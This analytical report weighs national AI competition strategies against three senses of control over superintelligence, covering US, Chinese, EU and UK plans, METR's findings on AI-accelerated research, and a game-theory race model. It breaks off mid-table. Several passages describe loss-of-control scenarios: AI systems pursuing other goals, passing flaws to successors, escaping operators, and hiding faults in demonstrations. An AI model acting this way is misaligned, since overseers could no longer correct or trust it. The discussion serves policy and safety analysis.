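# Can Economic and Geopolitical Competition Coexist with Control of Superintelligence?

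## The argument, and three meanings of control

Governments and companies compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), to sell it, and to decide who else may use it. Some companies say their goal is superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Critics object that a country could win by every measure its government uses and still not know how to keep control of such a system, or of the discovery that produced it. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "winning" and "control" mean, and each word has several meanings.

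### Superintelligence, and the American "Super Intelligence"

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, and definitions vary slightly. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) survey expert opinion in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and describe superintelligence as AI that surpasses the brightest human minds in all domains or, on a stronger reading, all of humanity combined. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could automate most of the tasks people now do.

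Some American legislators have proposed a bill to ban superintelligence, which Congress has not passed. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill's definition covers both AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields and AI that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The second category is based on danger rather than intelligence, so a system that is good only at designing pathogens might qualify.

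Since the autumn of 2026, the US executive branch has used almost the same term for a much wider range of systems. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The operative sentence, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, gives SI the meaning that federal law already gives AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by humans. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The administration's stated reason for the change, in a fact sheet quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, is that the old term implied mere imitation of human intelligence.

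The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to send him draft legislation with a federal definition of SI. No draft had appeared publicly by 4 December. That may mean little. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order leaves open whether the proposal will ever be made public, and that only Congress can change the statute. Shamik reports in *'Accuracy in language'* that, on the day the draft was due, Trump announced that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, would soon make the new term mandatory.

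So an American official who claims a lead in "Super Intelligence" is claiming a lead in today's AI. The single word "superintelligence" still has its older meaning.

### The breakthrough, and how near it is

A key breakthrough is an advance that moves a developer decisively towards superintelligence. It might be an algorithmic insight, a training method, the automation of AI research, or a set of model weights. Weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Some breakthroughs leak more easily than others. A thief has to reach and copy a large file to steal weights, but someone may be able to explain an insight in one conversation.

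Suppose a laboratory finds a method that lets AI systems do most AI research. Before, the pace of its research depended on the number and skill of its human researchers. Now the AI systems can design and run experiments, then use the results to train better systems that do the same work faster. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. Chips and electricity still limit the pace, though the systems may ease those limits by designing better chips.

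Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought, the "dominance doctrine", which holds that the laboratory's lead could only grow from then on, and that even a small lead would become impossible to close. (A lead is the time by which one developer or country is ahead of the next in capability.) This is conjecture, and it assumes that each improvement makes the next one no harder to find and that rivals do not get hold of the method.

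No laboratory is known to have such a method, but the example is more plausible than it used to be. From August to October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the developer Anthropic and interviewed its staff, publishing the result as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the figures. On well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models at close to twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's own index of benchmark results gave a figure of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's broader judgement was that the true figure lay between 1.3 and 3. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research,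 but was quite uncertain about that number.

This is some way short of the laboratory in the example. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use the models mainly as assistants, and that fully autonomous contributions do not yet drive the work. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the models' abilities, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff guessed at gains in their own working speed as high as twelvefold. METR treated those guesses as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company.

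Anthropic's own statements are consistent with this. In September it said that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Its safety policy also sets a threshold at the point where AI assistance doubles the pace of progress in capabilities. In a stock-market filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared that this threshold had been met, based on what it expects from future models (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. METR suspects that the threshold was met sooner. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already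 crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

All of this concerns one company, and most of the numbers came from that company's own data. Still, the company and its outside reviewer both accept that AI has sped up AI research by a given amount, though they now disagree about when it began to do so.

### Possession, command and behavioural control

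In the earlier example of the laboratory with a new method, the question "Does it have control?" could be about the method, the people, or the machines.

**Possession** means deciding who has the breakthrough and keeping others from copying or stealing it. A laboratory can lose possession even if everyone agrees on who gives the instructions and its AI researchers carry them out faithfully. An engineer might join a competitor and remember the essentials, or a foreign intelligence service might copy the weights. The laboratory's own systems would behave as before, but a second organisation would have the breakthrough, possibly without the safeguards, and the laboratory could not take it back.

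Companies can treat even an explanation as something to guard. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

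**Command** means settled and accountable authority over who may direct the system and for what. Suppose nobody has stolen anything and the systems do precisely what they are told. The chief executive tells them to build the next product, the board wants a halt while it takes advice, and a defence ministry claims the whole operation under emergency powers. Nobody can say whose instruction counts. It may be worse if one man is clearly in charge and nobody can overrule him. Obedient systems would not stop him from misusing the organisation. A leader who wants to do that usually needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom will refuse or talk to a journalist, and a workforce of AI systems under reliable behavioural control would do neither. The same problem arises at the level of the state. Amadori and colleagues note that it is unclear whether a state that "won" an AI race could remain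 internally stable.

**Behavioural control** means that the system does what those in command intend, and that they can correct or stop it. It can fail even when the weights are secure and the chain of authority is undisputed, because the systems may pursue something other than what their operators asked for. Automated research adds to the danger because the systems train their successors. A flaw in one generation can pass into the next, and human reviewers, who cannot read experiments as fast as the machines run them, come to rely on summaries that the machines write. If someone catches the flaw and the systems accept correction, it is an expensive bug, but it becomes loss of control if people can no longer reverse it.

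People disagree about how likely this last failure is more than about anything else in the subject. Those who hold the dominance doctrine assume that whoever builds a superintelligence will have the technical means to control it. Amadori and colleagues contrast this with an "extinction doctrine", which also expects rapid progress but holds that developers are not on track to have those means in time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold it back. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei asserts rather than argues that good practice and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable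 level. Mowshowitz largely accepts the claim for today's systems. The disagreement is over whether it holds for much more capable ones, and it can't be tested on a superintelligence because none exists.

Steps that strengthen one kind of control can weaken another. Anthropic's redactions may well have protected its possession of whatever is driving the speed-up, but they also left the public to take METR's judgement on trust, which weakens outside scrutiny of the company and its models. McCandlish openly accepted this drawback. A government that classified the method in the laboratory example would face the same tradeoff, because fewer people could object to how it used the systems and fewer could notice if the systems were going wrong.

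### What the powers are trying to win

The policy writer Anton Leicht argued in July 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing had decided what victory in AI would mean. His AI Frontiers article *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) describes three aims competing for influence over policy.

Some want military victory. They expect advanced AI to give a decisive advantage, through cyberattack or better strategy, so they want to build it before the enemy does and guard it closely. They worry even about friendly countries, which may let chips reach the enemy or have secrets stolen by spies.

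Others want to win economically, and think of AI as more like oil than a weapon. In their view, the winner sells to everyone and gains leverage from their dependence, so tight export limits mostly hurt the seller. Leicht read the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as an example of this strategy, and suggested that China might be pursuing it too by giving away models nearly as good as the best.

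Spheres of influence are a hybrid in which a great power sells access on conditions that bind other countries into alliances, and shuts its adversary out of their markets. Leicht finds precedents in the Biden administration's framework for chip exports and in China's Belt and Road infrastructure deals.

Which aim makes sense depends partly on facts that nobody controls, such as how quickly fast followers can reproduce a guarded model. If they can do it within months, guarding the model achieves little. When Leicht wrote, the leading open models trailed the best models by about half a year.

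These aims fit poorly with the three senses of control. A government seeking military victory has strong reason to care about possession, because a weapon the enemy can copy confers no advantage. A government seeking sales has less reason. It can offer access over the internet and keep the weights at home, but if it releases the weights to win users, it deliberately gives up possession. None of the aims requires settled command. All of them give governments some reason to pursue behavioural control, because customers and generals dislike products that disobey. But buyers can object only to the faults they see, so a system that behaves well in every demonstration will sell even if it has hidden faults.

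### The premises, and what would test them

The critics' argument then comes to this:

1. Governments measure success in AI by market share, influence and a lead over rivals.
2. Success of that kind does not by itself bring possession, command or behavioural control.
3. Pursuing it can use up the time, secrecy and cooperation that control needs.

If all of this is true, a government can win by its own standards and still have a control gap, the difference between what its competitive strategy provides for and what the three senses of control require. This conclusion is more modest than some critics want, because it does not imply that competition rules out control.

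Readers can check whether governments really judge success this way by reading their strategies and budgets. Trump's remark that "Whoever wins AI wins", quoted by Business Standard, supports the premise, though it is only a remark. A paragraph about safety in a strategy would hardly count against it. A strategy would be stronger evidence against the premise if it treated losing control as losing, for example if it specified when a training run must stop and named an official who can stop it.

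The United States has moved a little in that direction. On the day of the terminology order, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. It covers the monitoring of models' alignment during training, but it is voluntary and provides for no common auditor or testing method. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has been reworking a bill to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Control is therefore on the agenda, but it is not yet part of what officials mean by winning.

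The claim that winning brings no control is not true by definition, because a leading company has more money for security and can more easily wait. It may also lead other companies to adopt responsible practices. Amodei says that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in it. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but replies that Anthropic, by racing to superintelligence in order to set the example, leads others to race too, and that a company could set the same example from second place.

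Military victory is the hardest case for the critics. If the dominance doctrine is right, the winner could stop every other AI programme by threat or force, so winning would give it possession. But the doctrine assumes behavioural control and does not settle the question of command. The critics' premise is therefore easiest to challenge on possession and much harder to challenge on the other two. Evidence that developers with larger leads regularly spend more on securing and testing their models would count against the premise. It would gain support if market leaders had their weights stolen or their systems disobeyed instructions.

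The claim is that competition can use up what control needs, so a few good examples are enough to establish it. The dispute is over how much and how often this happens. Anthropic acknowledged the pressure in its prospectus, warning investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports. Yet Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research aimed at more capable successors. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably lost much of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model. If so, competition did not use up all the time available for control.

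Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can know whether the work was delayed, since only the company saw the original schedule and only the company decides when the work is good enough. The objection is fair, though its author believes some delay took place.

Rivalry gives a developer a strong motive to keep its methods secret, but equally strong motives to hire from competitors and to ship products that others can study. Cooperation looks more fragile. Anthropic invited scrutiny from METR and then, by its own account, removed evidence because it could accelerate other AI developers. The most useful evidence for judging the premise would be an independent record of how much testing, delay and disclosure developers gave up when a competitor caught up.

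## What national strategies say they are competing for

In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's special adviser on AI, told an audience in Washington that the United States would have won the AI race if American technology made up "say, 80 percent of global compute" in five years' time, according to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions*. Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. CIO Dive also quotes him as saying that if the Chinese company Huawei held 80 percent of the market, "that means we lost".

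One adviser's remark is not enough to show what governments want, so we ask four questions about each national strategy: what counts as success, which of the three kinds of control it covers, who is responsible, and what would make the state stop or slow a project.

### Winning by market share

Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, expressed a similar view three months after Sacks, saying that "the metric is market share", according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He meant the share of the world that uses American chips, models and applications, and he suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Axios called this aspirational because usage on Chinese systems is hard to count. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that four of the six most-used models on the OpenRouter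 leaderboard in April 2026 were Chinese. But this count is partial, because OpenRouter is a single marketplace for developers and leaves out everyone who uses a company's own app.

Sacks and Krishnan were also measuring slightly different things. A data centre in Jakarta that ran Chinese models on American chips would count towards Sacks's 80 percent, but Krishnan would count the models as a loss. The difference matters for policy on selling chips to China. At the event where Krishnan spoke, Dario Amodei argued that these sales are counterproductive because the chips help to improve Chinese models. Krishnan answered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress.

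Neither measure depends on whether anyone controls the systems. An AI that had escaped its operators would still count towards the American share if it ran on American chips.

The official US strategy, the White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), has the same emphasis. It opens by saying that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" and that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits (reproduced in *Noteworthy*, 2025, an annotated edition by the Washington think tank CNAS). So the critics' first premise is accurate for the United States.

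There is a reasonable case for judging success by market share. A country that buys American chips and models also trains its engineers on them and writes its software for them, so its next purchase is likely to be American too. The seller can then attach conditions. Under the Action Plan, export deals must meet security requirements approved by the US government, and officials are to explore chip features that verify location. If the same country bought from Huawei, the US government could attach no conditions. Market share could therefore help spread good methods of control, provided the seller has them and insists on them.

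It is uncertain how long that influence would last. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that AI products have the network effects that keep customers with a dominant supplier. Users switch models when another is cheaper or better. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge strong arguments on both sides. Their point applies better to models than to data centres and their chips, which are expensive to replace.

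The share test also assumes that no single laboratory will pull far ahead in developing superintelligence, an assumption Sacks made fairly explicit in August 2025. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his claim that "Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that five major American companies were competing closely at the frontier, with no one model dominating the others, but added that this could change. If one laboratory does pull far ahead, the test loses most of its meaning, because counting the American chips in the world's data centres would reveal very little about who controls that laboratory's systems, or whether anyone does.

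By July 2026 Sacks was citing the AI race as a reason not to let the government block model releases. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, which beat leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40 percent lower cost. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, objected to a push for federal agencies to approve models before release, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." He preferred to address risks "in a targeted way". Five weeks earlier Anthropic had proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests.

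He has a point about the limits of an American gate, since US regulators cannot directly stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights. But that does not affect whether an American company can control its own system.

### The parts of the American plan that deal with control

The Action Plan contains a good deal more than deregulation and exports, though critics sometimes write as if it didn't. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces the text without the introduction.

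In one passage, the White House concedes that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. It recommends a research programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), systems for controlling AI, and robustness against deliberate manipulation. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency would lead the programme, with help from the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The same subjects are to have priority in the next national research plan, and academics are to probe AI systems for faults at a hackathon.

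The Plan also gives CAISI the main role in evaluation. CAISI is to work with developers to test frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and to check adversaries' systems for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Defence, homeland security and intelligence officials are to help American developers guard against hackers and insiders. The Plan also calls for data centres that can resist attacks by the most capable foreign states, for use in the government's most sensitive work.

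The White House pays real attention to behavioural control and possession, and its reasoning comes from competition. It wants predictable systems so that the armed forces can use them where lives are at stake. To that extent, the critics are wrong to treat competition and control as opposed.

This reasoning covers only systems that the government means to use, though, and the most dangerous system might be one that a company runs internally to do AI research. The recommendations never mention superintelligence or specify when a training run should stop. One passage comes close to the idea of a key breakthrough. The White House expects that future discoveries may transform what AI can do, says it is imperative that America "remain the leading pioneer of such breakthroughs", and recommends more research funding.

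The Plan would restrict possession of AI in some ways and widen it in others. It proposes tighter export controls and better laboratory security, but it also encourages developers to release open-weight models because these could become global standards. It leaves the choice between open and closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". That may be sensible for today's models, but it would let a private company decide irrevocably whether the whole world gets a key breakthrough.

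The Plan barely addresses who would command AI systems. Its closest recommendation is that the Defense Department arrange priority access to computing in a national emergency. This would determine who gets the computers, but not who may direct a system running on them or who could overrule that person.

Like most of the Plan, the passages on control came with no budget, completion dates or new power over developers. The White House (2025) counted more than 90 federal actions and promised them "in the coming weeks and months". McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the contents as nonbinding policy goals. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the research agenda ambitious and far-reaching, and noted that some of it echoed the federation's own proposals. The American Enterprise Institute's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), by contrast,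 listed interpretability and model behaviour among the Plan's "high-stakes gaps". The Plan has a section on those topics, so the complaint is probably about how little the government had committed itself to do.

Some of the work has gone ahead. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which found that they lagged American models in performance and security. The evaluation was useful work on behavioural control and also good publicity for American exports. In January 2026 the House Science Committee (2026) held a hearing on how the White House was coordinating the Plan across agencies and what Congress could add. The Plan sets no milestones for control research that would let an outsider tell whether an agency is late.

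Later American texts have not filled the gap. According to a White House fact sheet relayed in 1news.az's *Белый дом*, the administration has committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up discoveries in science, medicine, energy and manufacturing. It also sent Congress legislative recommendations in March 2026. The statement of purpose in the September order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence", printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, emphasizes promise and "limitless opportunities" and mentions no danger. The White House unveiled its voluntary accord with six companies on the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating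 them.

The bluntest statement came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered that AI be integrated into a range of military systems and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). Alignment here means roughly what this report calls behavioural control. Hegseth may be right about some office software, or even some weapons. But if he means it as a general rule, he concedes the critics' case, because he ranks speed above control before anyone knows how large either risk is.

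### Selling the stack

The recommendation on exports has received more follow-up than the one on control research. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security measures and applications (*Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Chosen groups may get faster export licence reviews, better access to federal credit, and advocacy by American officials abroad.

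The selection rules show what the government hopes to gain from this help. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, each group must name a target market, identify its foreign competitors there, and say why its offer would advance American interests. A proposal does better if American involvement could steer a customer away from Chinese technology. Officials also consider end use, cybersecurity and "other risk mitigation considerations". These conditions mostly concern who possesses the technology, though the Commerce Secretary could interpret "risk mitigation" to include whether a model behaves as intended.

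The U.S. Department of Commerce had received 78 proposals by July, according to unwire.hk's *特朗普政府擬選逾 20 間 AI「國家冠軍」 NVIDIA、OpenAI 入圍助拓海外市場* (2026), which stresses that selection does not guarantee a loan, licence or order. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海* reports that the department chose the first 33 groups on 16 November for the programme, now called the American SI Exports Program. The department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced a deal that month to export tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips to Qatar. The department also tightened the rules on sales to some other foreign data centres the same month, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

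The programme may achieve less than these numbers suggest. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warned that it should not become a way of approving deals that companies would have made anyway. But it shows how this government acts on a goal it takes seriously. The government named a responsible official, opened applications on a fixed date, published criteria and offered money and staff, while the Plan's recommendations on control come with nothing comparable.

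### China, the European Union and Britain

China's main domestic AI strategy measures success by adoption. The "AI Plus" policy, issued in August 2025 by the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, coordinates the work. The policy also calls for monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response. In its recommendations for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party continues in the same direction. It uses competitive language about seizing the commanding heights of AI's application in industry, but this refers to the use of AI in factories and services.

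China deals with control mostly in other documents. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, presented in Shanghai in July 2025, is non-binding and proposes international cooperation on risk assessment and testing, with a central role for the United Nations. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published that September, is more specific. It lists loss of control over advanced AI among the risks and recommends that people keep the ability to intervene in extreme situations. It comes closest of the texts considered here to treating a loss of control as a failure of national policy. However, the framework is guidance, and the committee cannot halt a training run.

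Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades, points out that the Chinese government reviews models before public release. The review largely concerns what a chatbot may say to the public, and it comes after training, so a laboratory could build a dangerous system and use it internally without submitting it for review.

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan, from April 2025, is mainly about capacity. The Commission wants to mobilise €200 billion of investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres it calls gigafactories, and to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Control is covered by a separate law, the AI Act, which lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The American plan includes no such legal power. But the power applies to models on the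 European market, so it may not cover a superintelligence that is being developed in California and isn't on sale in Europe.

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025, aims for economic growth and a British stake in the technology. Clifford wanted British companies at the frontier and a twentyfold increase in public computing for research by 2030. He also recommended continuing to support the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models and studies how people might lose control of them. The institute depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to block a release.

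| Strategy | What counts as success | Control it addresses | Who is responsible | What would stop or slow a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Action Plan | Global dominance and the largest AI ecosystem | Possession and behavioural control; command barely | Different agencies for each item; CAISI for much of the testing | No stated trigger |
| US export programme | Foreign buyers choosing American packages over Chinese ones | Possession, through conditions on security and end use | Secretary of Commerce | Refusing a designation or licence, which stops a sale but not a training run |
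| China: AI Plus and the five-year plan | Adoption across the economy | Some behavioural control, through risk monitoring | National Development and Reform Commission for AI Plus | No trigger for stopping training; separate rules require review before public release |
| China: Global AI Governance Action Plan | International cooperation, with a central role for the UN | Behavioural control, in general terms | No single body | Nothing binding |
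| China: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Safe and trustworthy AI | Behavioural control, including loss of control | Developers and users, on the advice of a standards committee | Recommended human intervention in extreme cases |
| EU AI Continent Action Plan | Computing capacity, investment and adoption | Mostly left to the AI Act | European Commission | Restriction or recall of a model under the AI Act |
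| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan | Growth, computing capacity and British frontier companies | Behavioural control, through research and testing | Science ministry, with the AI Security Institute | No power to block |

This means the critics' first premise needs some adjustment. The United States measures success by market share and its lead over a named rival, while China's domestic targets concern adoption and the Europeans worry mostly about having too little computing power and too few companies of their own. Each strategy assigns the work of promoting AI to somebody, but none specifies who would have authority over a superintelligent system if a company built one.

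### A marathon instead of a sprint

Some analysts think that governments should worry less about frontier AI and more about how AI is used. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) argues that the competition will be a long one over diffusion, meaning the spread of AI through the whole economy, and that national strategy should reflect this. It contrasts this with a view it attributes to national security circles, that America and China are racing to build AGI and the first to get there will win within a few years.

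This view has some historical support. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained more from inventions such as electricity by training enough people to use them widely than by inventing them first. Similarly, a capable AI model will not make a country much richer if hospitals and factories don't use it.

Diffusion also gives a state ordinary reasons to care about control, since hospitals and factories are slow to adopt software they don't trust. The state also has to live with the faults of last year's systems, which makes it harder to assume, as it might in a short race, that it can deal with safety once the race is over.

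The marathon strategy is weakest on superintelligence. It assumes that capabilities will arrive gradually and that rivals can copy them, so no single discovery will settle the contest. If a laboratory found a method that compounded its lead, another country's excellent adoption of AI in its hospitals might count for little. If the laboratory lost control of the resulting system, widespread adoption would not protect the country and might make things worse by giving the system more places to act. Such an event may be unlikely, but a strategy for diffusion still needs some provision for it.

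American strategy documents focus more on spreading the use of AI, and less on racing to AGI, than the speeches suggest. In its Action Plan, the White House says the bottleneck is not necessarily the availability of models but slow adoption by large organisations, and it calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. Sacks complained in a June 2025 speech that Washington treated diffusion as "a dirty word". Graylin's claim that the United States is sprinting towards AGI while China deploys useful products therefore fits some American companies and officials better than the government's published strategy.

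### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American companies and politicians often justify moving fast by saying that China will build superintelligence first if they slow down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to win a race to AGI or superintelligence, and that the American belief in one could help bring it about. Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that each side sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which then looks like proof that the race was real all along.

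The published policies support Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, and so does some of Beijing's behaviour. Axios reported in September 2025 that the Chinese government had told its technology companies to stop buying chips from the American firm Nvidia. Graylin adds that when Washington later allowed sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, Beijing made companies seek approval to buy it. He also says China's build-out of AI infrastructure is a fraction of America's. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away, and that the first to build it would rule the world, would probably take every chip it could get. Beijing seems more to be preparing for a long contest in which it doesn't want to depend on a rival's suppliers.

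Graylin overstates his case in places. He writes that neither country's 2025 action plan mentions the other country, but the American plan has a section headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". He also attributes China's open models to competition between companies rather than a state plan, though he grants that the state can direct those companies when it sees a critical national interest.

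Other researchers see embedding AI throughout the economy as a route to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes a local programme to do this in industry, commerce and public administration, where systems could become more capable by learning from real-world data. If this is right, a policy such as AI Plus could serve both diffusion and the pursuit of AGI. Chinese companies are certainly interested in AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has named it as his company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, publicly described a path to artificial superintelligence.

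Separating the Chinese state from Chinese companies resolves much of the disagreement. Several Chinese companies want to build AGI or something beyond it, and Kimi K3 is evidence that they can get close to the frontier. There is much less evidence that the Chinese state has made this its overriding goal. The state could have a secret programme that published plans would not reveal, but that possibility alone is not enough to support the claim that American developers must hurry because Beijing is racing.

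The distinction is only somewhat reassuring for control. Beijing may have less to lose by agreeing to limits if it is not racing. But if its companies are racing anyway, it shares Washington's problem that someone under its jurisdiction may build a system that was never part of the national strategy.

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of the best Chinese models, in July 2026, it planned to publish the weights eleven days later. It would be strange for a government to allow this if it thought it was in a winner-take-all race. If Beijing began to forbid such releases and to concentrate its scarce computing power in one or two laboratories, Ó hÉigeartaigh's reading would become much harder to defend.

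## What formal models of a race predict

A government that believes its rival is racing has a reason to hurry too, even if the belief is false. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to work out how strong that reason is. Several researchers have built small models of an AI race to study when competitors would still choose to be careful. Most of these models have only two players and a few parameters, so they can't forecast what the US or Chinese government will do. They are more useful for identifying the assumptions that lead to the conclusion "we must race".

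### A race in which carelessness helps

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and much-cited model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

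A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, it gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable both of them are. Call the difference in capability the lead. The follower can win only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than the lead. It has two options:

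- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e, so this option is worth s × (1 − e).
- It can undercut the leader. To do so it must bring its own safety down to just below s − lead, which is then also its chance of success and its payoff.

Letting the leader win is at least as good as long as s × (1 − e) ≥ s − lead, which simplifies to s ≤ lead / e. The leader wants s to be as high as possible, because s is its own chance of success. It therefore chooses s = lead / e, or 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 it produces these results:

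| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster | Follower's payoff, whether it gives way or undercuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 0.8 |

So a lead does increase safety in this model, but how much depends on how badly each side wants to stop the other. If the lead doubled to 0.4 and enmity also doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. Controls on chip exports might likewise fail to improve safety if they held China back but also persuaded Beijing that an American victory would be intolerable.

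The formula gives the leader's best case. If the follower is already more reckless than it needs to be, the leader has to take more risk to keep up, and at an enmity of 0.4 the leader's safety could settle anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5. This follows from Armstrong and colleagues' set-up, though they don't discuss it.

A lead of 0.2 means that the leader could give up 0.2 of its score to extra precautions and still tie. It is not a length of time, and converting months into this unit requires knowing how long the precautions take. If taking full precautions rather than none would delay a project by thirty months, a six-month lead is 0.2. If the delay would be only six months, the same lead is 1, and the leader could take every precaution without falling behind, however much its rival hated the idea of losing.

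### More rivals, and more knowledge about them

To study larger races, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than taking risks. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (including their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

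| Race | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
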